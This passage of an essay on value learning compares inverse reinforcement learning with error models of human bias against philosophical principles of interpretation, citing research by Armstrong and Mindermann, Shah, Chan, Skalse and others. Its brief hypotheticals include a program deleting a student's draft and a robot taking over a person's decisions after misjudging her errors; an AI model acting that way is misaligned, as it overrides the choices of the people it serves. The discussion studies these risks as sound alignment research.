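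where θ is the level of suspicion at which β has fallen to a half and *k* is how sharply it falls around that level. If *k* is 10 and θ is 0.5, a choice with a 10% chance of being biased gets a β of 0.98, and one with a 90% chance gets 0.02. Suppose three evaluators commit a fallacy and a fourth answers correctly. With the same β for everyone, the program learns to prefer the fallacy. With these values, the fourth evaluator outweighs the other three.

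They tested the method on questions designed to bring out biases such as the gambler's fallacy, using simulated feedback that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger of two sets of questions, a language model gave the correct answer 42% of the time before training with the method and 68% afterwards. Training on the same feedback with a fixed β reduced its accuracy to about 2%. Lower fixed values of β didn't help, as we would expect from the woman's 20 lunches. The method depends on recognising the bias. For four kinds of bias, the language model acting as judge did little better than guessing, and the method improved on training with a fixed β by one percentage point at most.

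Horter and colleagues' program makes weaker use of an error model than Evans and colleagues' does. When β is near zero, the program ignores a biased choice, whereas a model of how the bias works can extract information from that choice, as the discounting model did from the doughnut. If all four evaluators had committed the fallacy, the program would have had no correct answer to learn from.

### How far ahead do people look?

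A chess player takes an undefended pawn and loses her queen two moves later. A pawn is usually valued at 1 point and a queen at 9, so she lost 8 points on the exchange. A program that assumes she foresaw losing the queen should infer that she wanted the pawn more, or that she was trying to lose the game. If the program instead assumes that she looked only one move ahead, it can infer that she was trying to win and didn't see the threat to her queen.

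*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) builds this kind of limit into the error model. It assumes that a person has the same goals throughout but looks further ahead in some situations than in others. For each depth of planning, the program computes how someone would act if they counted rewards that many steps ahead and used a rough estimate for everything beyond. It then explains each choice as a mixture of these planners, with weights that depend on the situation. It might give the most weight to a planner who looks one move ahead when explaining the player's blunder, and to one who looks further when explaining her careful endgame.

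People also get better with practice. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier work on people's errors, including that of Evans and colleagues, assumed that a person's way of choosing stays the same while the program observes her. If a newcomer to a town eats at a bad restaurant for a week before finding a good one, a program that assumes this will give her first week as much weight as her second.

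Programs can also infer a person's limits. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) simulates a planning game played on a branching tree of hidden rewards. A player pays 1 for each reward she clicks to uncover, then picks a path and collects the rewards along it. The simulated players looked one, two or three levels ahead and remembered only the last few rewards they had uncovered. The program used Bayes' rule to infer from a player's clicks how far ahead she was looking.

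The choice of tree matters because a player can't show that she would look three levels ahead in a tree with only two. Dubey and colleagues therefore used the program to search for the trees expected to be most informative, and found that no single tree was best for every purpose. Unlike a value learner, their program was given what every player wanted, because the experimenters had chosen the rewards.

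## What happens when the assumed errors are wrong or unknown?

If designers don't know what mistakes people make, a value learner can't discover them from behaviour alone, however much it observes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Lewis had said much the same about an interpreter who knew every physical fact about Karl.

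Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, so it includes all of the person's rationality, irrationality and bias. A value learner observes only the behaviour and has to infer both parts.

### Three explanations of a cup of tea

Suppose a man always takes tea from a machine that also serves coffee. At least three combinations of reward function and planner fit what he does.

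| What the drinks are worth to him | How he chooses | What he takes | What a helpful robot should bring him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea 1, coffee 0 | He picks the drink worth most | Tea | Tea |
| Tea −1, coffee 0 | He picks the drink worth least | Tea | Coffee |
| Tea 0, coffee 0 | He takes tea whatever it is worth | Tea | Either |

Watching him take more tea won't help, because all three explanations predict it. A new situation won't help either. If the machine starts serving hot chocolate and he switches to it, we can give chocolate a value of 2 in the first explanation and −2 in the second, and have him take chocolate regardless in the third.

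The proof shows that even a program given the person's behaviour in every possible situation can't rule out any reward function, because a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed behaviour is compatible with all of them.

A robot that can't tell which drink the man wants could toss a coin, and it would then bring the wrong one half the time, whichever he prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that robots in this position can't guarantee a better result. Whatever the robot does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the maximum possible.

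### Why simplicity doesn't help

Nobody would take the second and third explanations seriously, and an obvious way to exclude them is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that would write it out.

Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the man's behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour alone. But the strange explanations are hardly any longer than that description. We can add one line to it, such as "he does this whatever the rewards are". We can also reverse the sign of every reward and have him pick the lowest, which takes only a few more characters.

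A sensible explanation of people's behavior probably needs more than a record of what they did. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. We would call this a bias, but a full account would have to specify how much of each offer was bias, and why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. We can't learn either from the offers alone.

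Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step as a conjecture and concede that an explanation's length depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was a single character. But in any ordinary language, the sensible explanation is about as long as one in which the person has the opposite goals and always chooses badly. So even if the conjecture is false, we can't tell a person's goals from their exact opposites by preferring the simpler explanation.

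### What the designers have to add

To infer people's goals from their behaviour, designers need what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. These are assumptions about which goals people are likely to have, or about what counts as roughly rational, that nobody could deduce from the behaviour itself. For example, designers might assume that people usually get more of what they want than they would by acting at random, which would rule out the idea that the man picks the drink he likes least. They might also assume that a choice someone regrets was probably a mistake, which would help them interpret the smoker who wishes to quit. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

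They also point out that people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Since the proof applies to human interpreters as well as to programs, they conclude that people must share some normative assumptions.

Looking inside a person's head might provide some of the information that behaviour can't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player called Alice at the end of a hand. Her full house beats anything Bob could hold except four tens, but Bob has been playing as if his cards were very strong. Alice matches his bet instead of folding. She may want the money and be judging her chances by the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, believe from his confidence that he has the better hand, and want to flatter him by letting him win.

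If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided the variable labelled "cards" stood for the cards. A brain has no labels, so we would first have to interpret its parts, just as Dennett said we would have to interpret sentences written in the head.

Christiano had made a related point in 2015 with what he called the easy goal inference problem. In it, a program has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations, and it only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought even this problem was wide open.

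Suppose a program has to play chess on behalf of a beginner. If it models her perfectly and copies her, it will play like a beginner. To play better, it has to know which of her moves were mistakes, and it can predict her moves accurately without knowing that. Christiano therefore wrote that the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". He allowed that simple error models work in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company, where it isn't clear what a perfect person would do.

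A program with the wrong error model will correct things that aren't mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a robot trying to do the best for an irrational person has a reason to take over her decisions. If it has misjudged which of her choices are irrational, it may override the ones she cares about most.

### When a lapse reveals more than a good decision

These results concern what a program can learn without any assumptions about error. Designers usually make some assumptions, and researchers have tested how much it matters whether those assumptions are correct.

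Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulated people because nobody can check what a real person wants without making assumptions about that person's biases. They started with the Bellman equation, which a perfect planner uses to calculate the value of a situation from the immediate reward and the value of what follows. They then altered one part of the equation at a time. For example, they made the planner too optimistic by distorting the probabilities, and short-sighted by having it look only a few steps ahead.

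The experiments covered eight kinds of irrationality at different strengths, in 20 small random worlds with 64 possible reward functions each. A program was given the exact form of each simulated person's irrationality, observed up to 30 steps, and used Bayes' rule to infer the rewards. For every kind except a distorted sense of the size of gains and losses, at least one strength allowed the program to learn more than it learned from a perfectly rational person.

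The woman who stopped for a doughnut on her way to lunch shows how an error can be informative. If she had been perfectly rational and walked to the café, we would have learned only that she valued the meal more than the doughnut. Her lapse also put a rough upper limit on how much more she valued it. Random errors can be informative too, because they become rarer as the difference in value between two options grows.

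Chan and colleagues found the same effect with a simulated driver. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whichever of four reward functions they had. Those who planned only three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The program inferring the reward function began by giving each of the four a probability of 25%. It typically still gave the right one about 25% after watching drivers who planned seven steps ahead, but about 50% after watching drivers who planned three steps ahead.

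All of this depends on the program having the right error model. When it instead assumed that everyone was rational apart from random error, it did far worse, sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because he never considers a larger one further away. The program assumes he considered both, so it infers that the distant reward can't be much larger.

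An approximate error model was often good enough to avoid this. In many cases, a program given the kind of irrationality but not its strength did much better than one that assumed random error. So did a program that assumed one form of short-sightedness when the simulated person had another. This is encouraging for designers who know roughly what mistakes people make, but each simulated person had only one bias, while real people have many at once.

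### Learning the errors from data

A student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late after several sleepless nights. People would usually say he underestimated how long it would take. A program that looks only for hyperbolic discounting might instead decide that he enjoys writing through the night. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) joke that the program might then delete his draft so that he could enjoy writing it again.

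They tried to avoid such mistakes by training a neural network to reproduce the person's planner, whatever its biases were. Armstrong and Mindermann's result meant that they had to assume something, so they assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This still allows for someone who consistently does the opposite of what he should, so they tried adding one of two further assumptions. The first was that the program knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. The second was that the person is close to rational, so the network first learns to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusts to fit the person.

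They tested both versions on 12 kinds of simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids, in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. They then found the best possible plan for the rewards the program had inferred, and measured how much of the greatest possible true reward that plan earned.

| What the program does | Average share of the greatest possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes people choose perfectly | 67.0% |
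| Assumes random errors only | 79.7% |
| Learns biases, knowing the rewards in some tasks | 89.5% |
| Learns biases, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learns biases without either assumption | 2.6% |

The last row suggests that Armstrong and Mindermann's result is a practical problem as well as a theoretical one. The program in the third row did best, but it was given the rewards behind 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations.

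All five programs used neural networks that planned imperfectly, and they lost more reward from imperfect planning than they gained from learning the biases. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, a program that calculated the best plan exactly earned 98.1% of the possible reward, while the network that had learned from known rewards earned 86.9%. The exact program assumed near-perfect planning, yet it also beat the learning programs on people who discounted hyperbolically but made no random errors. It failed badly when people made random errors, earning only 8.7% with those who followed the Boltzmann formula. Better networks would reduce the loss from imperfect planning, but the learning programs would still need their assumptions.

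### How accurate does an error model have to be?

No error model will ever match people exactly, so it matters whether a small mismatch leads to only a small mistake about what they want. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that it can lead to a large one. When people can vary their actions continuously, then for any set of observations there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the error model predicts but whose goals are very far from those a program using that model would infer. To construct such a person, however, Hong and colleagues had to change her behaviour at exactly the actions the program observed, which they thought was unlikely to occur in practice.

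They also proved a more hopeful result:

average squared error about the goals ≤ (2 ÷ *c*) × *D*

Here *D* measures how much the person's real behaviour differs from the assumed behaviour, and *c* is larger when behaviour distinguishes more sharply between possible goals. Halving *D* halves the limit on the error. The result requires behaviour to change in an orderly way as goals change. Roughly, if caring more about something makes a person less likely to take an action, caring about it even more can't make the action more likely. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases meet this condition, but they describe a simple navigation problem that doesn't.

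Hong and colleagues tested the idea on 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The program had to infer where the pad was. The players didn't allow properly for gravity and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways, which could mislead a program that modeled them as excellent pilots. Hong and colleagues gradually replaced the model of an excellent pilot with one trained to imitate the players. The closer the model came to the players, the smaller the program's error, and no small mismatch caused a large error. But the program had to infer only one number, the pad's position, which is much easier than inferring what someone wants from life.

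Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which mismatches a program can tolerate even with unlimited data. They found that a program that assumes perfect choice can't safely tolerate any. One that assumes Boltzmann rationality can tolerate a wrong value of β, the number that measures how reliably people choose well. If we need to know only the best course of action, and not how the others compare, it can tolerate almost any kind of error, provided that people take the best action more often than any other in every situation. The woman at the doughnut shop doesn't meet this condition, because once she is there she usually buys the doughnut.

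Neither assumption protects a program that is wrong about how much people discount the future. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate showed that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount rate can allow a program to infer goals almost unrelated to people's real ones.

Their proof changes the reward function in ways that work like loans. Suppose the program assumes that a person counts a reward one step away at 91% of its value, when the true figure is 90%. We take a reward function that fits her behaviour, add 100 points for entering a certain room, and subtract 109.89 points at the next step as repayment. At the assumed rate, the repayment counts as 109.89 × 0.91, or 100 points, so the loan wouldn't change what she does, and the program has no evidence against it. At her true rate, the repayment counts as only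 98.90 points, so the loan is worth 1.10 to her. A loan of 10,000 points would be worth 110, which could outweigh everything she really cares about.

A program that avoided such odd reward functions could escape this problem. Skalse and Abate accept that narrowing the range of possible goals may help, as long as the person's real goals stay within it. Hong and colleagues in effect did this by assuming that a single reward function fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases, since many reward functions usually fit equally well. They also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between two sets of goals. A man who slightly prefers tea and one who slightly prefers coffee are very close by that measure, although their preferences are opposite.

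The two sets of theorems are compatible. Better error models improve a program's inferences when other assumptions have already narrowed down the possible goals. Without those assumptions, a nearly correct error model doesn't guarantee good inferences.

### Ten million choices

Researchers can train a model on a very large record of what people do, instead of modelling biases one at a time. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) did this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Their model, Centaur, predicts behaviour in any psychological experiment that someone can describe in words. They collected more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments, and used them to train a language model further. According to heise online's *Study*, they started from Llama 3.1, an open model made by Meta.

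Centaur could give an interpreter far better expectations than her imagination can, at least about people like those in the experiments. But Whalen reports in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior* that most of the participants were educated people from industrialised Western countries. Marcel Binz also told Whalen that other researchers still needed to validate the model.

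Even a model that predicted people's choices perfectly wouldn't identify their mistakes. It would predict both the $5.40 that students wanted for their mugs and the $1.56 that others would pay, but it wouldn't settle whether owners overvalue their mugs, buyers undervalue them, or both prices are reasonable because giving up a mug really hurts. A program acting for an owner would need that answer to decide whether to sell the mug for $3. It should accept if the mug is really worth $1.56 to the owner and refuse if it is worth $5.40.

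Shah and colleagues' experiment shows how much prediction and understanding can differ. They also measured how well each program predicted a person's moves in new grids with the same rewards but with the walls moved. These are the results for the perfectly rational person.

| What the program does | Moves it predicted correctly | Share of the greatest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes near-perfect planning, calculates exactly | 25.7% | 98.1% |
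| Learns biases, starting from a perfect planner | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Learns biases without any such assumption | 72.4% | 2.6% |

The program that predicted the person's behaviour best learned almost nothing about what he wanted. The comparison slightly understates how well the exact program predicted him, because several moves are often equally good and it got no credit for predicting one he didn't choose. Still, someone who chose between these programs by how well they predicted behaviour would have picked the one that was worst at learning what he wanted.

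Which choices count as mistakes also depends on the standard of rationality. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found in *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023) that AI researchers have no single definition of rationality. The chess player who took a pawn and lost her queen made a mistake if rationality means always making the best move, but she may not have if it means making the best use of limited time and computing power.

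A large record of choices could still help if it included tasks where we know what people want. When experimenters pay participants for each point they score, we can usually treat a choice that throws points away as a mistake, though some participants may care more about finishing early than about the points. A program could learn people's mistakes in these experiments and then look for them elsewhere, as Shah and colleagues' program did when it knew some of the rewards. This would work only if people made the same mistakes outside the laboratory. Shah and colleagues thought it a strong assumption even that people have the same biases in different tasks.

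Asking people which of their choices were mistakes would help, but they don't always give a stable answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people chose between gambles that are a well-known test of decision theory. The participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other side. A program that relied on their answers would need a way to choose between those they gave before hearing the argument and those they gave after.

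## Are value learners with error models following the principle?

Some value learners with error models follow part of the principle. If a program infers what people want while allowing for their tendency to give in to temptation near a doughnut shop, it does much of what Grandy recommended. But his principle covers more than choices between restaurants, and he intended it for a different purpose.

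Writers on value learning usually take their philosophy of interpretation from Dennett. They don't seem to mention Grandy, so we have to infer how his principle compares from how the programs work. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, comes nearest to a general comparison by describing inverse reinforcement learning as a form of rational interpretation. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies Davidson, Lewis and Dennett to the opposite case, in which people interpret machines. In this version of Lewis's problem, the interpreter knows all about a program's computations and surroundings and has to work out its goals and its model of the world.

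### Programs that never find a mistake

A value learner that assumes perfect choice resembles an interpreter who follows strict charity, since both attribute an odd desire before they attribute a mistake. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is usually charitable about beliefs as well, because it assumes the person knows how her surroundings work. When the woman on her way to lunch buys a doughnut, such a program can't attribute the purchase to bad reasoning or a misjudged distance, so it can only change its estimate of what she wants. Lewis's charity also required desires to be reasonable, but the program can attribute any desire its designers have allowed for.

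If an interpreter can choose the beliefs too, strict charity can explain almost anything. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) proved a result of this kind in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, which develops a mathematical version of Dennett's ideas. They describe a system by a goal and by the environment it takes itself to be in. A description is permissible if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of reaching that goal in that environment. Every system that behaves deterministically has a permissible description under which any other behaviour would do worse.

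We can construct such a description by supposing that the system believes any other behaviour would permanently prevent it from succeeding. On this account, the woman bought a doughnut because she thought walking past the shop would ruin her life. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such explanations will often be useful, but their framework doesn't yet rank one permissible description above another. The principle of humanity does, by favouring the description in which her beliefs and desires fit together most like other people's.

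One proposed design explicitly uses charity as a criterion. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* describes a program with unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of a person's brain. The program would look for the decision procedure that matches the brain's causal structure, summarises its behaviour compactly and maximises charity. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* lists more detailed criteria, including consistent probabilities and actions that serve the person's goals. The program has to balance these criteria against the facts about the brain, so it could still find that someone was irrational.

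### A likely mistake or an unlikely wish

Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. De Font-Reaulx uses this example to explain how a program can use Bayes' rule to infer a person's beliefs and desires together. If the program already has data showing that Ben hates anchovies, that is some evidence that he picked up the can by mistake.

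Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 0.2% chance that Ben wants anchovies today and a 20% chance that he wants tuna. People who want anchovies always pick them up, and people who want tuna pick up anchovies by mistake 3% of the time. The chance that Ben wants tuna but picks up anchovies is then 20% × 3%, or 0.6%, and the chance that he wants anchovies and picks them up is 0.2%, so the mistake is three times as likely. For a customer with a 5% chance of wanting anchovies and the same 20% chance of wanting tuna, a real wish for anchovies would be about eight times as likely as the mistake.

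The rarer a mistake is, the more the program counts it against an explanation, just as the interpreter who followed humanity did at the roulette table. But Ben's case doesn't distinguish humanity from the more refined versions of charity, because a reasonable man can misread a label. Alice, the naive planner who set out for the café and ended up eating doughnuts, is a better test, because she knew where everything was and still failed to foresee her own choice. A program that attributes this failure to her because such failures are common goes beyond charity.

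Grandy's translator and the value learner also both start with an assumption about people that they can't get from the behaviour they observe. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a program needs such assumptions, and *Humans interpreting humans*, a blog post about the same problem, proposes one very close to Grandy's principle. The assumption is that other people's views of what a person wants and how rational he is are evidence of what he really wants and how rational he really is. If a man turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face, he is probably angry with you, and nearly everyone would agree, including him. The post explains this by saying that people judge others with much the same mental machinery they use to judge themselves.

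This resembles the self-projection reading of humanity. Another post, *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, suggests something more like the empirical reading. If a program already understood human concepts, its designers might only need to point it to psychology research and tell it to treat the research as roughly true. Where the two proposals conflict, the mug experiments favour the second, since people agreed with one another about what price owners would ask and were wrong. But the program would also learn the psychologists' judgements about which choices are mistakes.

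### Where random error fits

Boltzmann rationality allows mistakes, so it isn't strict charity. But it treats a mistake as less probable the worse it is for the person, whereas under the principle of humanity the probability depends on how often people make that mistake.

Suppose that tuna is worth 5 to Ben, anchovies are worth −5 and β is 1. If he has to choose between the two cans, the formula puts the odds against his taking the anchovies at about 22,000 to 1. If he only mildly preferred tuna, so that anchovies were worth 3, he would take them 12% of the time. The more Ben hates anchovies, the lower the probability the program assigns to his taking them by accident. In a real shop, he might check the label a little more carefully if he hated them, but not thousands of times more carefully.

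Random error also has no consistent direction. We assume that the student who missed his deadline underestimated the work, because people usually do. But as Shah and colleagues point out, a program using the Boltzmann formula can't rule out the opposite explanation, that he overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

A program that uses the formula is therefore closest to a lenient form of charity. It treats small mistakes as more likely than large ones, whether the agent is a person, a rat or a faulty robot. This does fit people in one respect, since they often take more care when more is at stake.

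### Meanings, concepts and reasons

Grandy was writing about translation, and he tested his principle by asking which of two men Paul was talking about. Interpretation in this tradition has to explain what people's words and concepts refer to. Siantonas, for example, begins by asking what makes the word "table" and the corresponding concept mean tables. Evans and colleagues' program didn't have to work out what anything referred to, because its designers gave it a map with a café, a noodle shop and two doughnut stores. It inferred only what Alice believed about these places, how much she valued them, and how she planned and discounted future rewards.

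Outside a simplified map, a value learner can't avoid questions about concepts. *The artificial intentional stance*, a blog post that builds on Dennett, gives the example of someone who wants to eat a strawberry. A program can't learn this desire by describing the strawberry in terms of particles and adding a rule that the person has desires. It also needs something like our ideas of eating and of a strawberry. Otherwise it might not account for why a tube of strawberry-flavoured nutrients would disappoint the person.

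Chatbots interpret what their users say very well, but they learn most of what they know about meaning from text. The error model that their designers apply to people's ratings is separate and much simpler, and it does little to determine what a user's words refer to.

Grandy's principle is also about how beliefs and desires are related, and a list of rewards leaves most of this out. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. A program that uses inverse reinforcement learning might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, but she wants the vaccination only because she doesn't want the flu. If having the flu is worth −100 to her, and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%, then the vaccination is worth 100 × 0.06, or 6. If she learns that she is already immune, it is worth nothing, but a program that had recorded only the 6 would still value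 it at 6.

Knowing people's reasons also lets us infer wants they have never acted on. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin would not like a scorpion in his bedroom, without having seen him near one, because a scorpion threatens other things people care about. The usual designs leave this kind of inference out, but designers could add it without giving up value learning, by representing one want as depending on another. De Font-Reaulx proposes doing this with causal networks.

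### Predicting people and helping them

Grandy wanted translations that would help us predict what people do, whereas a value learner has to find out what people want so that it can help them get it. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* draws the same contrast with Dennett, who treats things as rational agents in order to predict them.

The man who always takes tea shows why the purpose matters. "He likes tea" and "He dislikes tea and picks the drink he likes least" predict the same choices. An interpreter who cares only about prediction can use either, but a robot that is about to bring him a drink needs the correct one, because they differ on whether he would like tea.

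The principle of humanity rules out the second explanation, because people's desires and actions aren't connected that way. But Grandy argued for the principle on the grounds that we can't predict people whose pattern of thought is too strange for us to follow, and the pattern in the second explanation is easy to follow. His argument therefore doesn't support the part of the principle that a value learner needs, which is to choose the most human interpretation among those that predict equally well.

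*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* rejects the natural defence that the man really does like tea. It treats a person's preferences as an interpretation that comes easily to other people because of how their minds work, not as a fact about the person. On this view, an AI that could predict everything we do might conclude that we are fully rational, and "It would not be wrong." A reader commented that he prefers a happy and meaningful life to one of pure agony, and that anyone who denied this would be mistaken.

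I think the reader is right. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour can't settle what someone wants. Something else might settle it, but a program that observes only behaviour can't use a fact it can't detect, so its designers have to add the assumption that people mostly choose things they like.

### Who supplies the likeness to people?

Grandy's translator can use herself as a model because she is a person, but most value learners have no reactions of their own to consult, so their designers have to specify what people are like. Evans and colleagues chose the two kinds of error that their program could attribute to Alice, and the range of strengths it would consider. According to *Humans interpreting humans*, designers often make such choices without stating them, by picking suitable scenarios and adjusting the model until the simulated person behaves like a human. The post does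 not object to this as long as the designers admit that they are projecting their own view of human rationality.

On the self-projection reading, then, the designers follow the principle, and the program only carries out their instructions. This distinction matters less on the empirical reading, where an interpreter needs accurate expectations but doesn't have to resemble the creature she is interpreting. A biologist can predict that a toad will swallow metal pellets without feeling any urge to swallow them herself.

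A more serious problem is that the designers can list only a few errors. Suppose Alice went into the second doughnut store because she saw a friend through the window. Evans and colleagues' program would have to attribute this to temptation, a false belief, a liking for doughnuts or chance. A person told about the friend would understand at once, because she knows thousands of such things about people.

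A program that learns people's errors from data could eventually identify far more of them. But the data don't show what people wanted, so Shah and colleagues had to supply that information in one of two ways. When they gave their program the rewards in some tasks, they had in effect done part of the interpreting for it. When they instead started it with a perfect planner and let it adjust, they made charity its starting assumption. Henderson's linguist similarly assumes that speakers are mostly sensible until she can explain how they really think.

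### What makes a choice a mistake?

An interpreter who follows the principle of humanity doesn't have to call anything a mistake. She can say that a roulette player expects black after six reds, and predict the next bet, without calling that expectation a fallacy. Stich thought we would be better off without a theory of what people ought to believe and want. But a value learner that acts on people's behalf needs such a theory, because it has to decide which of their choices to help with and which to correct.

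The usual solution is to bring back rationality as the standard. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) identifies this as one of four ideas behind much work in the field. On this view, being rational means maximising expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.

Dennett's softer approach to irrationality, which Stich calls the idea of "imperfect intentional systems", anticipates how this works in a value learner. We begin with a theory of an ideally rational system, describe variations on it with particular defects of memory or reasoning, and test which one best predicts a given person or species. Evans and colleagues built their program in nearly this way, though they don't present it as Dennett's idea. They first defined someone who has all the relevant knowledge, doesn't discount the future, and is rational except for some randomness in her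 choices. They then added false beliefs and discounting. If we set the discounting to zero and make her beliefs accurate, we get the original model back.

Stich objected to giving the ideal such a privileged place in an account of how people think. The objection has less force here, because a value learner also uses the ideal to identify what to correct. It can also use rationality as a standard without assuming that people meet it. A teacher marks an arithmetic test against the right answers and can still find that the whole class got question six wrong. Similarly, Evans and colleagues' program can infer that Alice discounts steeply, which a program that assumes perfect choice can't do.

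So these programs don't make human rationality true by definition. But their designers decide in advance what counts as a mistake, and no amount of behaviour could lead a program to classify Alice's discounting as reasonable.

The standard depends on what should affect a choice, as well as on logic. According to *Normative assumptions*, we call people irrational when their choices change for reasons that shouldn't matter, so rationality is largely a theory of what doesn't matter. Someone who prefers cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch isn't being inconsistent, because the time of day affects what we feel like eating. Most people would say a random number shouldn't affect what you offer for a bottle of wine, but they may disagree about whether standing next to a doughnut shop should affect what you have for lunch.

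Designers could take the standard from the person herself. The MetaEthical.AI proposal does this by distinguishing between changes in her values that follow from her own criteria for deciding what to value and changes with other causes, such as noise or bias. One online commenter doubted that we can always tell these apart, remarking that "One person's bias may be another person's taste." *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's older suggestion of asking what we would want if we were idealised, for example by knowing more and thinking faster.

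These standards can give different answers even when the interpretation is complete. De Font-Reaulx imagines someone who values smoking because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health, and who would not smoke otherwise. We already know what he believes, what he wants and why, so the principle of humanity has no further role, and we need ethics to decide whether an AI should help him to smoke.

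### Which programs come closest?

| Kind of value learner | Mistakes it expects | Closest rule of interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes perfect choice | None | Strict charity, except that desires can be unreasonable |
| Assumes Boltzmann rationality | Random ones, with costly ones rare | Lenient charity |
| Has biases that designers specified | A few that psychologists have found in people | Humanity, for a narrow range of choices |
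| Learns biases from data | Any that the data reveal | The empirical reading of humanity, if it has other evidence of what people want |

Programs with specified biases have the better claim to following the principle at present, because they attribute particular errors on Grandy's grounds, that we should expect people to make them. Programs that learn from data could go much further, but they also need assumptions. Shah and colleagues recommend combining data with what we already know about human biases. A sensible translator similarly starts with some idea of how people think and lets the villagers correct it. But she also works out what their words mean, which none of these error models does.
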